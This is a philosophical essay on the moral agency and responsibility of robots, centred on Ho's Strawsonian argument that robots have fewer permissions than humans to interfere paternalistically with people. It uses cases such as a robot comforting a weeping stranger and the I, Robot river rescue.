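Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, thinks that a robot could be responsible in some ways and not others. According to Gogoshin's summary, Tigard relies on David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to an agent if it reflects the agent's character. An agent is answerable for conduct that reflects its judgements about what is worth doing, and accountable for conduct that reflects its regard for other people. The tenant might call the removal robot unreliable and ask why it ranked the later booking higher, but he could not sensibly be angry at it for caring so little about him, because it does not care about anyone.

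Tigard thus grants whatever kinds of responsibility the robot's capacities support and withholds the rest. This approach suits people whose capacities are incomplete, and it avoids drawing a single line between members and outsiders. But it is unclear how much attributability means when applied to a machine. The tenant might also call his car unreliable without criticising its character. Tigard admits that what he describes differs from the robust responsibility of human agents.

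In a later article, Tigard asks whether responsibility depends on facts about an agent or on how others react to it. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, gives much more weight to the reactions. People don't check whether a colleague has a mind before thanking her, and even a court can only infer a defendant's intentions from how he and his actions appear. Coeckelbergh concludes that people may ascribe "virtual" agency and responsibility to a robot to the extent that it looks like a free and moral being.

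Virtual responsibility justifies only virtual blame. The tenant may tell the robot off, and the robot need only look unhappy in response. Coeckelbergh has little enthusiasm for such punishment, which might satisfy a wish for revenge but would probably make society less humane. He also thought in 2009 that no robot yet looked like a moral agent. Until one does, he would blame the users and designers, who must then show that they were not responsible. But he notes that designers can give a robot whatever appearance they want, so a removal company might deflect criticism by buying robots that look more remorseful.

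Society can set rules for robots before philosophers settle these questions. Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, distinguishes moral producers, who have duties, from moral consumers, to whom others have duties. Chickens may be only consumers, and a combat robot that decided whom to shoot might be only a producer. Some people deny that a machine without feelings can be either. Torrance replies that society would still need a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral expectations about how people and robots treat each other. Fields such as nursing and policing would each have their own guidelines, which manufacturers would build into the machines before mass-producing them.

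Paraethics gives robots rules to follow without requiring anyone to believe that they are really responsible. But it does not settle whether the robot in the park should leave when the weeping man tells it to. Torrance wants robots' conduct to approximate acceptable human conduct, which suggests that if the woman may stay, the robot may too. Ho denies this. Someone can therefore give robots a lower moral status than people and still hold them to the same standard of conduct, so Ho needs a separate argument to show that robots also have fewer permissions.

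Brey divides "moral factors", which include people as well as artefacts, into intentional and accidental ones. A traffic controller and a speed bump are both intentional factors, because somebody meant them to make driving safer, while a pothole that happens to slow traffic is an accidental one. When the removal robot fails to arrive, an investigator who followed Brey would look at the robot's ranking rule, the booking software and the company's habit of taking too many orders. The investigator would then divide the responsibility among the people involved, since Brey thinks artefacts bear none.

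Brey refuses to call artefacts moral agents partly because of how people can influence them. We can reason with a driver, but we can only install, alter or remove a speed bump. A robot that understands speech is a less clear case, because the tenant can tell it why it should honour the earlier booking, and it may then come to the right address. Brey could reply that the tenant has only changed the robot's settings by talking to it, but then he has to explain what more happens when someone persuades a driver.

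### Tools, property and the blame for harm

Others would exclude robots from the moral community entirely. Deborah Johnson holds that computer systems serve the purposes of the people who design and use them, and Miller similarly regards existing robots as instruments that people ought to keep under tight control. He distinguishes control from authority. A manager has authority over a porter, who can recognise an order as legitimate or refuse an immoral one. If robots are subject only to control and not to authority, Miller argues, they cannot hold institutional roles in any deep sense.

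Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in a 2010 essay with the deliberately harsh title *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people own robots and that the law should treat them as property. She warned that people who regard a machine as a companion are likely to make poor decisions about resources and responsibility. In later work she opposed building artificial moral agents at all. Gogoshin observes that her opposition gives some indirect support to those who believe that people could build them. Bryson's main claim is about what people should choose to make, so a robot that behaved impeccably would not refute it.

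Johnson and Bryson share a practical worry that calling robots agents gives their makers and users someone else to blame. If the wardrobe breaks the tenant's foot, the removal company can tell him that its robot decided to take the stairs. Legal personhood could make this worse, because the company might set up each robot as a separate legal person with hardly any money and tell victims to sue the robot instead of the company.

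One reply is that holding one party responsible does not make another less responsible. If two burglars break a window together, catching one does not make the other less guilty, and a company that sent out a badly tested robot is no less negligent because the robot also acted wrongly. Johnson herself once accepted something similar. Brey reports that she and Thomas Powers wrote in 2004 that even a speed bump is a moral agent, but held its designers responsible for what it does.

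List would also require robots or their representatives to hold assets or insurance. Where a robot cannot answer for itself, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for the harm even if nobody can prove fault. He does not want anyone to escape responsibility by saying that "the algorithm did it". Refusing to call robots agents would not remove that excuse. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines cannot predict what their products will do and so cannot be responsible for it. List doubts that unpredictability excuses anyone by itself, and Tigard agrees with Johnson's later remark that the responsibility gap depends on human choices.

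The worry that calling robots agents would let companies escape blame is therefore a better argument about the law than about what robots are. Good liability rules could hold companies responsible even if robots were called agents, and without such rules victims would suffer whatever the machines were called. The objection still has some force, because the tenant may hear the company's explanation long before he sees a lawyer. Anyone who calls robots agents should therefore say at the same time who must pay for the harm they cause.

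### If robots are persons, and if they are not

A secondary place would be unjust if the robot were a person. Someone with feelings and plans for her own life, who bore all the duties of an adult but was never a full member of the community, would belong to an underclass. People have often defended such arrangements by claiming that the people ranked lower had inferior minds, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of a theory that ranks robots below humans.

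Ho avoids this charge by excluding persons from his argument, but somebody still has to decide which robots are persons. According to Gogoshin, Danaher's "ethical behaviourism" is the view that we should attribute moral status to a robot if it behaves like those who already have it, because behaviour is the only evidence we have about one another. On this view, a robot that convincingly appeared to be suffering would deserve our concern now. Gogoshin disagrees, partly because people might spend their resources on machines that could not reciprocate, and partly because a criminal could build a machine that imitated pain to lure a good Samaritan.

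What a robot may do is a separate question from what others may do to it. If a robot with hidden feelings had to leave whenever a stranger told it to, it would lose something, but adults accept many such restrictions among strangers. It would be far worse if people could torment or scrap the robot in the mistaken belief that it felt nothing. Uncertainty about robots' minds is therefore a weak reason to let them overrule people and a much stronger reason to avoid cruelty to them. A defender of the secondary place can hold that robots have fewer permissions while leaving open how much consideration they deserve.

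If robots are clearly not persons, the opposite problem arises, because the word "member" implies a power to make demands that they would not have. A removal robot can ask the tenant to clear the hallway, but it has no interests that his refusal would harm, and any complaint would belong to the company or the next customer. Calling it a member might also encourage the loyalty that worries Bryson. It is probably clearer to say only that such a robot is subject to moral norms. Ho can accept this without weakening his argument, which requires that robots' conduct can be right or wrong but does not require that they be members.

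### Children, companies and guide dogs

Children already have a kind of secondary place. They have fewer permissions than adults, adults train them by praise and blame, and parents often answer for the damage they do. But this is weak evidence that a secondary place for robots would be harmless, because we restrict children largely for their own good and only until they grow up. Children also have very strong claims on other people throughout. A robot without interests cannot benefit from its restrictions, and nobody needs to prepare it for a better position.

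Companies are a closer match on liability, because they have duties, property and limited rights, and their feelings aren't at issue. But companies consist of people. One of List's referees suggested that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do, whereas a robot has no members. List replies that different mechanisms can produce this ability, just as different mechanisms can produce agency. That may be so, but a company has directors who can feel shame, and a victim of the ferry company could at least confront one of them.

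Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to step into the road when a car is coming, and few handlers would think this an insult to their autonomy. A guide dog differs from Ho's robot in nearly every other way. It can suffer, and hardly anyone thinks it acts immorally if it makes a mistake. But its interference is acceptable mostly because the handler has chosen to work with a dog that will sometimes disobey. The weeping man in the park has made no such choice, so the comparison supports robots that someone has agreed to rely on, but not one that comes upon a stranger.

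The positions differ more clearly on who is accountable for harm than on what a robot may do to people, a question several leave open.

| Position | Duties of the robot | Permissions of the robot | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent (Gogoshin) | To behave reliably as moral norms require | Left open | The robot, with institutions making amends where it cannot |
| Agent on the corporate model (List) | To judge its choices morally and act accordingly | Left open, apart from limited legal rights that its work requires | The robot, backed by assets or insurance, or else its representatives, owners or operators |
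| Partly responsible agent (Tigard) | Those that fit the capacities it has | Left open | The robot, but only in the respects its capacities support |
| Virtual agent (Coeckelbergh) | Those of the moral agent it appears to be | Left open | Users and designers, until a robot appears to be a moral agent |
| Subject of paraethics (Torrance) | Quasi-moral rules for its field of work | Whatever those rules allow | People, if robots cannot really be responsible |
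| Moral factor (Brey) | None | None of its own | The people in the network around it |
| Tool or property (Johnson, Bryson) | None | None of its own | Designers, users and owners |
| Secondary agent (Ho) | To conform to the moral norms that apply to it | Fewer than a person has | Left open |

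## Why might taking part in human relationships give a reason to interfere?

Ho's case for giving robots fewer permissions than people starts from P. F. Strawson's (1963) lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*. The lecture addresses a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what people choose. Pessimists feared that if determinism were true, nobody would deserve blame or punishment. Optimists replied that both would still make sense because they regulate people's behaviour. Strawson said he did not know exactly what the thesis was, but he thought philosophers could make progress by looking at how people feel when someone helps or hurts them.

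### Good will, ill will and indifference

Suppose a man treads on a climber's hand while trying to help her up a rock. It may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she would resent the contempt in a way that she does not resent the accident. Similarly, a tenant will feel grateful to a neighbour who clears the snow from their shared path as a kindness, but not to one who only wanted to get his own car out. Strawson calls feelings such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us. Sometimes the benefit or injury lies almost entirely in the other person's attitude, as with good manners or a deliberate snub.

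People expect some goodwill from anyone they deal with, though more from some than from others. Strawson includes friends, relatives, lovers and colleagues among these people, as well as "chance parties" to passing encounters. Two strangers who share a table on a train owe each other far less than two sisters do, but one can still resent the other for covering the whole table with his papers. We take the participant attitude when we see another person as someone in a relationship with us, from whom we can expect goodwill and respect.

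The alternative is the objective attitude, which means regarding someone as a thing to manage, treat, train or avoid. A nurse who takes this attitude to a delirious patient may pity or fear him, but she does not resent his insults. In Strawson's words, if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". He thinks that when we resent a wrongdoer, we still regard him as a member of the moral community who has failed to meet its demands. We do not regard him as a member if our attitude to him is wholly objective.

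The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* distinguishes two ways of giving up resentment. One is to accept an excuse. If a man stood on your foot because somebody pushed him, you stop resenting that act but continue to expect goodwill from him. The other is to decide that someone is not a suitable object of such feelings at all, perhaps because they are a small child or seriously mentally ill. An engineer who points out that a robot has no feelings is doing something closer to the second, because she is giving a reason to see all of the robot's actions differently rather than excusing one mistake.

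Critics dispute where Strawson draws this line. The Biopolitical Philosophy blog post *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) discusses objections to his exclusion of people he would have called insane or mentally disordered. Jules Holroyd, for example, objects that an account based on existing practices is ill-equipped to accommodate these people's point of view. Strawson admitted that his descriptions probably reflected his own time and culture.

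We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for example to plan a policy or to get relief from a difficult relative. But Strawson thinks nobody could keep it up towards everyone, even someone convinced of determinism. People never decided to take part in human relationships, and he compares their commitment to induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. We can criticise a particular prediction or grudge, but we cannot give up either practice as a whole, and he thinks neither needs justification from outside. Participation is therefore the default, and we need a special reason to withdraw from it.

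### From feelings to reasons

Strawson was writing about responsibility and did not ask when people may interfere with one another, so Ho has to explain how attitudes such as gratitude and resentment could give anyone a reason to act. He relies on Gary Watson's 2014 interpretation of the lecture. Ho quotes Watson's argument that the reactive attitudes support a framework of norms, because sentiments are ways of valuing and "valuing is taking certain considerations as reasons". For example, a woman who is fond of her brother values how his life goes, so if he has an exam tomorrow, she takes this as a reason to ring him tonight. On Watson's reading, our commitment to such attitudes partly defines what counts as a reason for feeling or doing something.

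However, people can take something as a reason when it isn't one, as when a gambler bets his savings on a horse because it has a lucky name. Ho (2020) therefore separates two claims he finds in Strawson. The psychological claim is that people naturally take the participant attitude towards each other. The normative claim is that the resulting expectations, and the resentment people feel when others fail to meet them, can be legitimate if they stay within reasonable limits. Ho needs the normative claim because a habit of expecting kindness would not by itself give anyone a reason to be kind.

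Strawson offers some support for this argument. He says that people who demand goodwill for themselves normally also demand it for others and feel bound to show it. If a woman may properly resent a stranger's indifference when she falls over, she has some reason not to be indifferent when he falls.

Ho acknowledges that the lecture is notoriously hard to interpret, and Watson's is one reading among several. McGeer (2014), for instance, defends an "avowedly consequentialist" reading, on which Strawson's defence of responsibility depends more on the effects of our practices than most readers suppose. Ho's argument would work even if he were wrong about Strawson on some points, as long as ordinary relationships between people gave them reasons to show each other goodwill, whatever best explains those reasons.

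### Ho's argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument has seven steps:

1. A parent may sometimes force a child to accept treatment when another adult may not, even though the good done to the child and the violation of its will would be the same.
2. So a relationship can give one agent a reason to interfere that other agents lack.
3. Adult strangers are in a relationship too, because each can properly expect some goodwill from the other and resent its absence.
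4. This relationship gives each of them a pro tanto reason to show the other goodwill, and sometimes that means helping someone who has refused help.
5. Only a being with feelings and attitudes towards others can take part in such a relationship.
6. The robots in question have no feelings or attitudes.
7. So humans have a reason to interfere that these robots lack, and the equivalence thesis is false.

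Ho supports the first step with the example of the boy at the dentist's and that of James, a seven-year-old whose obesity endangers his health. James's mother, Mary, takes him to a doctor, David. Mary might be permitted to force James to lose weight even if David is not. The example is well chosen because David probably knows more than Mary about what would be good for James, so her permission cannot come from knowing better.

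The third step extends this to people who have no special tie. Jane falls on the stairs. She is not badly hurt, but she is in pain and cannot get up. Charlie, who has never met her, sees this and walks away without any sign of concern. Ho does not think Charlie was obliged to help, since Jane would soon be able to get up by herself. But he thinks Jane is justified in resenting Charlie, which she could hardly be unless Charlie had some reason to show concern. Charlie had this reason even though he felt nothing for her, so it cannot depend on his actually caring.

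The 2020 paper gives a similar example, in which someone leaving a library trips and drops an armful of books, and everyone walks past. The borrower should not expect every passer-by to stop, because some may have urgent business, and should not be furious with any of them, but moderate resentment seems fair. Ho also points out that people complain when a whole society has become cold and unfriendly. This complaint would be odd if all that strangers owed each other was to keep out of the way.

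These examples support a reason to show concern, but the fourth step requires a reason that can favour acting against someone's wishes. Ho therefore changes Jane's story so that when Charlie comes over to help, she waves him off and says she can manage. Ho thinks it would now be less appropriate for Charlie simply to pull her up, but Charlie may still say he would be glad to help and ask her again. Asking again is a very small act of paternalism, and many people would consider it polite.

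In a bolder example, someone is carrying several boxes down a flight of stairs. A passer-by offers to help and, when the owner says there is no need, insists and carries some of them down. This is paternalism by definition, yet Ho expects most people not to think it wrong. He adds that the owner may have been counting on the boxes as the day's exercise and will now have to exercise later, so the help did no good. Even then, the passer-by seems to have done no wrong, which Ho explains by saying that the act was kindly meant and did not go too far.

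Since the act brings no benefit in this version, goodwill is a better candidate for what justifies it. But perhaps the passer-by should not have interfered and has a good excuse, because he does not know about the exercise and reasonably believes that he is helping. On this view, goodwill makes interference easier to forgive but does not make it permissible.

Ho's view gains further support from friendships that begin with help that was unwelcome at the time. If the person who refused the help later changes her mind, she may value the friend more for having risked offending her. Many relationships would never begin if everyone gave up at the first refusal. People therefore have some reason to tolerate a little persistence from one another, though this does not help them decide which refusals to take as final.

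Ho calls the reason in the fourth step a human-relative reason. Like Mary's reason, it is agent-relative, but all humans capable of moral agency have it by default, without needing a particular tie such as motherhood. He thinks moral philosophers overlooked it because they had no occasion to consider moral agents who were not persons. As long as every agent under discussion had the reason, it made no practical difference whether it was relative to humans or neutral. The name is a little misleading because, according to a footnote in the 2020 paper, a non-human with feelings and a will of its own could also take part in relationships and have the reason.

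In Ho's view, this reason to interfere is only pro tanto, meaning other reasons can outweigh it, and any interference it supports must suit the circumstances and how well the people know each other. It therefore does not justify harassment. A friend who finds Jane on the stairs may insist more than Charlie may.

### How a behaviourist can appeal to feelings

Ho may seem inconsistent. He assumes that good conduct is enough to make a robot a moral agent, whatever produces it, but then says that the robot lacks a moral reason because it has no feelings.

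Ho replies that these are separate matters. A theory of moral agency is about whose conduct can be right or wrong, while a theory of normative ethics is about which facts make it so. Behaviourism counts more entities as moral agents, but it does not make fewer facts morally relevant. As a rough comparison, anyone who passes a driving test is a qualified driver, but whether they may take a particular car also depends on who owns it.

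Facts about people's minds clearly bear on whether to interfere with them. Deciding whether to interfere with a woman for her own good requires considering how she would feel, because her happiness is part of her good. The mind of the person who interferes can matter too. Ho imagines a woman with a loyal friend and a disloyal husband who no longer loves her. The friend may have a stronger reason than the husband to act paternalistically towards her, because love and loyalty are part of what gives such relationships their moral importance. A behaviourist about agency can accept all of these claims.

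A more thorough behaviourist might say that a robot that acts in every way like a caring person really does care. Ho finds this view of the mind controversial. If it were true, he says, the robot would have intentions and reactive attitudes and should count as a person, so his argument would not apply to it.

### Rescue by a person and rescue by a robot

Ho sets his main case in a society like that of the film *I, Robot*. Tom is seriously ill and in great pain. He has thought it through and is determined to end his life, but robots are everywhere, stronger and more agile than he is, and they will stop him however firmly he says he wants to die. Ho finds this awful. He then imagines that a woman called Rachel happens to pass by instead. She tries to talk Tom out of it, and when he does not waver, she stops him. Ho supposes that Rachel and the robots are equally within their rights, but he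 still finds her interference less awful because she acts out of care for Tom, while the robots do not care about him.

This comparison changes both whether a human or a robot interferes and how easily Tom could avoid the interference. He might easily not have met Rachel, but the robots are everywhere, so he can never carry out his decision. Some of what is awful about his life among them may come from living under constant guard. The 2020 paper has a fairer version, in which either one woman or one robot comes across a chronically ill man who asks not to be stopped. Ho's milder verdict there is that saving a life may justify either of them in stopping him, but the woman is more suited to doing it.

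When no life is at stake, Ho thinks the woman may do more than the robot. Once the weeping man in the park has told the robot to go away, it may notify the police or a crisis line, or contact the man's family, but it should not stay and keep trying to comfort him. The woman may stay because her persistence expresses genuine concern, which gives her an additional reason to interfere. The robot only behaves as if it were concerned. Ho compares it to the automated voices that answer many companies' telephones. Customers complain that these systems seldom solve their problems, but they also miss human warmth and feel that the company does not value them.

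A visit from the police might well intrude on the man more than a robot that goes on talking gently, so Ho cannot be judging these acts only by how much they interfere. One explanation, which he does not give, is that a robot that calls for help leaves humans to decide whether to insist. The man's sister or a police officer would have the human-relative reason that the robot lacks.

Some readers will think that the robot may stay, or that the woman should leave. Ho says his argument does not depend on their agreement, because it is based on Strawson's account of relationships and the cases only illustrate it. But this leaves him with less evidence that the human-relative reason is ever strong enough to change a verdict.

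The last case comes from *I, Robot*. Del Spooner, a police detective, distrusts robots although everyone around him relies on them. Years earlier, an accident threw two cars into a river, trapping him in one and a twelve-year-old girl called Sarah in the other. A passing robot could save only one. Spooner kept telling it to save Sarah, but it calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had only 11%, so it saved him. Spooner says that for somebody's baby, 11% is "more than enough", and that a human would have known that.

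A rescuer going by the odds would choose Sarah only if they counted her survival as more than four times as important as Spooner's, since 0.45 divided by 0.11 is about 4.1. Many people might do so for a child. Ho thinks that either choice was permissible, and that Spooner's hatred of robots therefore looks unreasonable at first. If a human lifeguard had made the same choice, few people would think Spooner right to hate lifeguards.

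But Ho finds some sense in Spooner's reaction. Suppose a woman called Angie had pulled him out. He could resent her for thinking she knew best, and tell her so. She might apologise and explain that she had meant no disrespect, and he might forgive her. This fits Strawson's account, in which someone who asks for forgiveness acknowledges that their attitude was open to resentment and disowns the attitude, and someone who forgives accepts this and gives up the resentment.

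None of this can happen with the robot. It did not save Spooner out of goodwill or overrule him out of ill will. Ho says it was not even indifferent to his feelings, because it had no will of any kind, so there is nothing in it for Spooner to resent. Ho allows that people can feel resentment towards machines, but he thinks the proper targets are the people who design or deploy them. He also thinks that anger at a person can relieve the frustration of being overruled, and that Spooner's frustration grows when he realises that anger at the robot is pointless.

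Spooner is angry partly because he thinks the robot should have chosen the child, and he might have been just as angry with a person who left her to drown. That part of his anger does not depend on the robot's lack of a will, so the case supports Ho only to the extent that Spooner also minds that a machine made the choice. Ho does not share all of Spooner's distrust, since he thinks people can trust reliable robots.

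People's frustration at being overruled by a robot is also separate from the robot's lack of a human-relative reason to interfere. If people find it more distressing to be overruled by a robot than by a person, that is a drawback of using the robot, even if there are no human-relative reasons. If people got used to robots and stopped minding, this drawback would disappear, but robots would still lack the reason.

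### Weighing the human-relative reason

Ho concludes that some interference is permissible for humans but not for robots. Ho also concludes that where both may interfere, the human is better suited to do so, other things being equal, because she has a reason the robot lacks in addition to those they share.

A numerical example shows how these conclusions fit together, though Ho does not assign numbers to reasons, and the example assumes that their weights can be added up. Suppose that the good of comforting the man in the park gives a reason to stay with a weight of 8, that his autonomy gives a reason against staying against his wishes with a weight of 9, and that the human-relative reason has a weight of 2. The woman's reasons for staying add up to 10, which is more than 9, so she may stay. The robot lacks the human-relative reason, so its reasons for staying add up to only 8, and it should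 leave.

With these weights, who interferes matters only if the benefit is between 7 and 9. If it is less than 7, even the woman should go, and if it is more than 9, the robot may stay too. An attempted suicide is therefore a poor test of Ho's first conclusion, because the benefit is usually far above 9.

Suppose a walker has twisted her ankle and insists on hobbling down an icy path alone. Carrying her down safely would do 12 units of good, and carrying her against her will again has an autonomy cost of 9. A robot with a good grip on ice would succeed 95% of the time and a human passer-by 70% of the time. The robot's expected benefit is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4. The human's is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, and the human-relative reason adds 2, for a total of 10.4. The chance of failure doesn't reduce the 2 or the 9, because someone who slips on the way has still shown goodwill and overridden the walker's will.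 Both totals are above 9, so either may carry her, but the robot is preferable.

A robot that is better at the job can make up for lacking the human-relative reason, so that reason may seem unimportant. A robot might also be the better choice because the task is dangerous for a human rescuer. Ho accepts both points but replies that such advantages depend on the situation. When a child is drowning, people who can swim may have a reason to jump in that non-swimmers lack, but nobody concludes that the two groups differ in any essential way as moral agents.

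The same is true on the icy path. If spikes on his boots make the passer-by as sure-footed as the robot, his total rises to 13.4 and he is the better choice. The robot was ahead only because of its grip, which some humans can match and some robots lack. The 2 units differ from grip because, in Ho's view, humans have the reason in every such situation, though its strength varies with the relationship, and his robots never have it by default. The equivalence thesis compares a human and a robot in the same situation, so it can allow for differences in skill but not for this difference.

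The practical importance of this reason depends on its weight, and Ho concedes that between strangers it is probably not very strong. If its weight in the park were 0.5 instead of 2, it would change the verdict only when the benefit was between 8.5 and 9, so with a benefit of 8 the woman would have to leave as well. The assumption that weights add up may also be wrong. A dinner guest has a reason to stay and help with the washing-up, but if his host firmly tells him to go home, it is natural to say that he no longer has that reason, rather than that it is outweighed. If the weeping man's refusal has the same effect on the woman's reason to stay, her total is 8, the same as the robot's.

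## Does it matter morally whether a person or a robot overrules someone?

In Ho's story, Rachel stops Tom from ending his life because she cares about him. Suppose a different passer-by, Victor, gets there first. Victor feels no more for Tom than a robot would, and grabs him only because he hopes somebody is filming. But as a human being, he takes part by default in what Ho calls interpersonal relationships. Does he have the reason to interfere that robots lack? Ho does not discuss a case like this, and his papers give some support to either answer.

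### Relationship or care

If the human-relative reason comes from the relationship itself, every human moral agent has it, including Victor. A footnote in Ho's 2020 paper excludes only people who lack moral agency, even temporarily, as someone in a delirium might. The relationship reading explains how Charlie could have had the reason without feeling any concern for Jane.

Some of Ho's remarks suggest instead that the reason comes from actual care. He points to Rachel's concern for Tom, the real feeling of the woman in the park, and the disloyal husband's lack of love for his wife. On this reading, Victor has no more reason to stop Tom than the robot has.

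The relationship reading draws the line between human moral agents and robots, as Ho wants. But it does not explain why a human's interference would be less awful, because Tom might well prefer the robot to Victor. It also has the strange result that Victor could keep talking to the weeping man in the park for the sake of his video, while a robot that said the same words would have to leave.

The care reading explains what is better about Rachel, but it groups Victor with the robot. A defender of the equivalence thesis can then say that caring about someone is part of an agent's situation, like having a good grip on ice. Ho answered the point about grip by saying that humans have the human-relative reason in every situation, but on the care reading they don't always have it.

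Ho could combine the two readings by distinguishing between having a reason and doing what it supports. A man who has hurt his sister has a reason to apologise even if he is not sorry, but saying sorry just so that dinner can start does not satisfy it. Victor has a reason to show Tom goodwill, because they are both participants, but grabbing Tom for an audience shows him none, so the reason does not help to justify it. This fits Ho's claim that the reason is a reason to show goodwill, and it explains why Jane can resent Charlie, who had the reason and ignored it.

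A drawback of this solution is that being human would not be enough to justify overruling someone. The father's reasons for diving in after his daughter justify what he does even if he doesn't think about them, but nobody can show goodwill without having it. So if the woman in the park were there only to collect material for a novel, she would have to leave when the man told her to, just as the robot would.

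### Scanlon on permissibility and meaning

Unless Ho relies on the relationship alone, he has to claim that an agent's attitude affects what the agent may do. Some philosophers deny that it usually does. Scanlon (2008) argues in *Moral Dimensions* that an agent's reasons mostly affect an act's meaning, which he defines as the significance for others of the agent's willingness to act in that way. He compares an army that bombs a military target with a terrorist campaign that kills the same number of civilians. The two seem morally different, and it is natural to explain this by the agents' aims. Scanlon thinks people who explain it this way confuse whether an act is permissible with how someone decided to do it.

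*Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard's review of the book, illustrates the distinction with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant does the right thing for a bad reason. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell borrows a sharper case from Judith Thomson. Alfred wants his sick wife dead and buys what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. He may surely give it to her, even though he means to kill her.

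Scanlon was writing about human agents, but his distinction is easy to apply to Tom. To decide whether she may pull him back, Rachel should consider how ill he is, how long he has been sure and whether anyone could relieve his pain. It would be odd for her to conclude that she may not because she isn't fond enough of him. And if she may pull him back, it is hard to see why Victor may not. Rachel's care does change how Tom has reason to feel afterwards. He might forgive her, but he could reasonably despise Victor.

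Ho treats both Rachel and the robot as justified, which fits this account. In a footnote about Spooner, he cites philosophers who think that a permissible act can still be blameworthy. But if Rachel's care affects only how awful her act is, the equivalence thesis could still be true, because it is about the reasons for and against acting.

Ho can avoid Scanlon's objection by returning to the relationship reading. Being fellow participants is a relationship, as being a girl's father is, and neither is a motive. But then Ho can no longer use Rachel's care to explain why she has more reason than the robot to interfere. He needs a kind of interference that an agent's goodwill can help to justify, and rescuing someone from death seems unlikely to be one.

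Scanlon does allow exceptions. Grover, in a review of *Moral Dimensions*, describes him as claiming that permissibility "rarely" depends on the agent's reasons. Cornell discusses one exception, discrimination. An employer who turns people away because of their race insults them, and the insult makes this impermissible. The motive matters because it helps determine what the act means. Markoč (2016), whose doctoral dissertation argues that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility, likewise denies only that they matter in their own right.

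Comforting someone may be another exception. Suppose a neighbour brings a widow soup and sits with her, and she later learns that he wanted to look over the house before making an offer for it. She may feel that nobody comforted her, even though she had the soup. A drowning man is saved whatever his rescuer's motive. Goodwill is therefore more likely to affect what someone may do in the park than at the river, because much of the good of staying with the man in the park is that he has company from someone who cares that he is unhappy.

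A critic could say this is just an ordinary difference in benefit. Perhaps the woman's company does the man 8 units of good and the robot's only 5. The difference would then disappear for a man who found the robot equally comforting. Ho has to say the woman would still have an extra reason to stay, because on his view the human-relative reason is separate from the good she does. That is harder to believe if the man doesn't mind which of them sits with him.

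### Respect as well as goodwill

Strawson's participants expect respect from one another as well as goodwill, but Ho bases a reason for interfering on goodwill alone. If the woman stays after the weeping man has told her to go away, her goodwill counts in her favour, but he could fairly complain that she is ignoring what he said. The robot has no attitude to him, so he could not accuse it of disrespect in the same sense. Being participants may therefore also give humans a reason against interfering that robots lack.

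Ho comes close to this conclusion but does not draw it. In the 2020 paper, he says that Spooner could resent a human rescuer for her lack of respect. She would have done something the robot could not do.

This reason against interfering seems especially strong when someone uses force on a competent adult. A woman who holds Tom down comes close to taking Strawson's objective attitude, even if she feels very warmly towards him, because she has, at least for the moment, stopped treating him as someone to reason with.

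A reason of respect that counts only against humans could change who may stay with the man in the park. The earlier example gave a weight of 8 to the good of comforting him, 9 to his autonomy and 2 to the human-relative reason, so the woman could stay but the robot could not. If the reason of respect has a weight of 1.5, the woman has 10 for staying and 10.5 against, so she has to leave as well. If its weight is 3, robots are sometimes permitted to do more than people. For example, if the good of comforting the man is 9.5, the robot may stay because 9.5 outweighs 9, but the woman must leave because she has 11.5 for staying and 12 against.

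If the 9 for autonomy already includes respect, as Ho might answer, then the same 9 should not count against both the woman and the robot, because a robot without attitudes cannot be disrespectful. If 2 of the 9 represent disrespect, only 7 counts against the robot and it may stay, which is the opposite of Ho's verdict. The equivalence thesis is false on any of these figures, because humans and robots have different reasons. But the figures do not show that robots should be more reluctant than humans to interfere.

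A better answer is that goodwill and respect seldom conflict when the interference is mild. Charlie can ask Jane a second time whether she wants a hand and still leave the decision to her. But even talk can be disrespectful. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, imagines parents who urge their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli when she comes home, although she protests. They don't force her, and eating it might be good for her, but Darwall finds the urging clearly objectionable. One explanation is that Charlie offers Jane help she can decline, while the parents press their opinion on a matter that is their daughter's to decide. The woman in the park is like Charlie if she tells the man that she will be on the next bench, and more like the parents if she keeps explaining why he shouldn't be alone.

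### What is wrong with paternalism?

Ho treats the harm to someone's autonomy as the same whether a person or a robot interferes. Whether he is right depends on what makes paternalism wrong, which philosophers dispute. Their accounts are mainly about human paternalists, so applying them to robots requires further argument.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, many theorists explain that certain acts are wrong because they interfere with people's autonomy. If that is the whole explanation, Ho is right that Tom loses the same choice whether Rachel or a robot holds him back. The case for stricter limits on robots then depends entirely on whether humans have a reason to interfere that robots lack.

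Seana Shiffrin puts more weight on the paternalist's motive. As Cornell quotes her, paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's, in matters that are properly that person's to decide, because they regard their own as superior. Shiffrin calls this "a special sort of insult to competent, autonomous agents". Jonathan Quong also defines paternalism partly by motive: the paternalist thinks poorly of another person's ability to manage his own affairs. In Cornell's example, a host who doesn't serve dessert because he thinks his guests are getting fat is being paternalistic, but a host who does the same to save money is not. A mindless robot does not regard anyone's judgement as inferior, so on this account it would insult Tom less than Rachel does.

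Cornell agrees that paternalism is insulting, but he thinks the insult lies in what an act expresses and does not require a particular motive. He imagines a park ranger who wants to protect some lichen and puts up a sign forbidding people to climb on the rocks. Climbers have recently had accidents there, so they assume the sign is for their own good. Cornell thinks they could plausibly call it paternalistic even though the ranger never thought of them. The same goes for laws. Some legislators may vote for compulsory motorcycle helmets to protect riders, others to cut health care costs, and others because a helmet manufacturer gave them money. Looking for a single intention behind the law is hopeless, but the law can still imply that riders cannot look after themselves.

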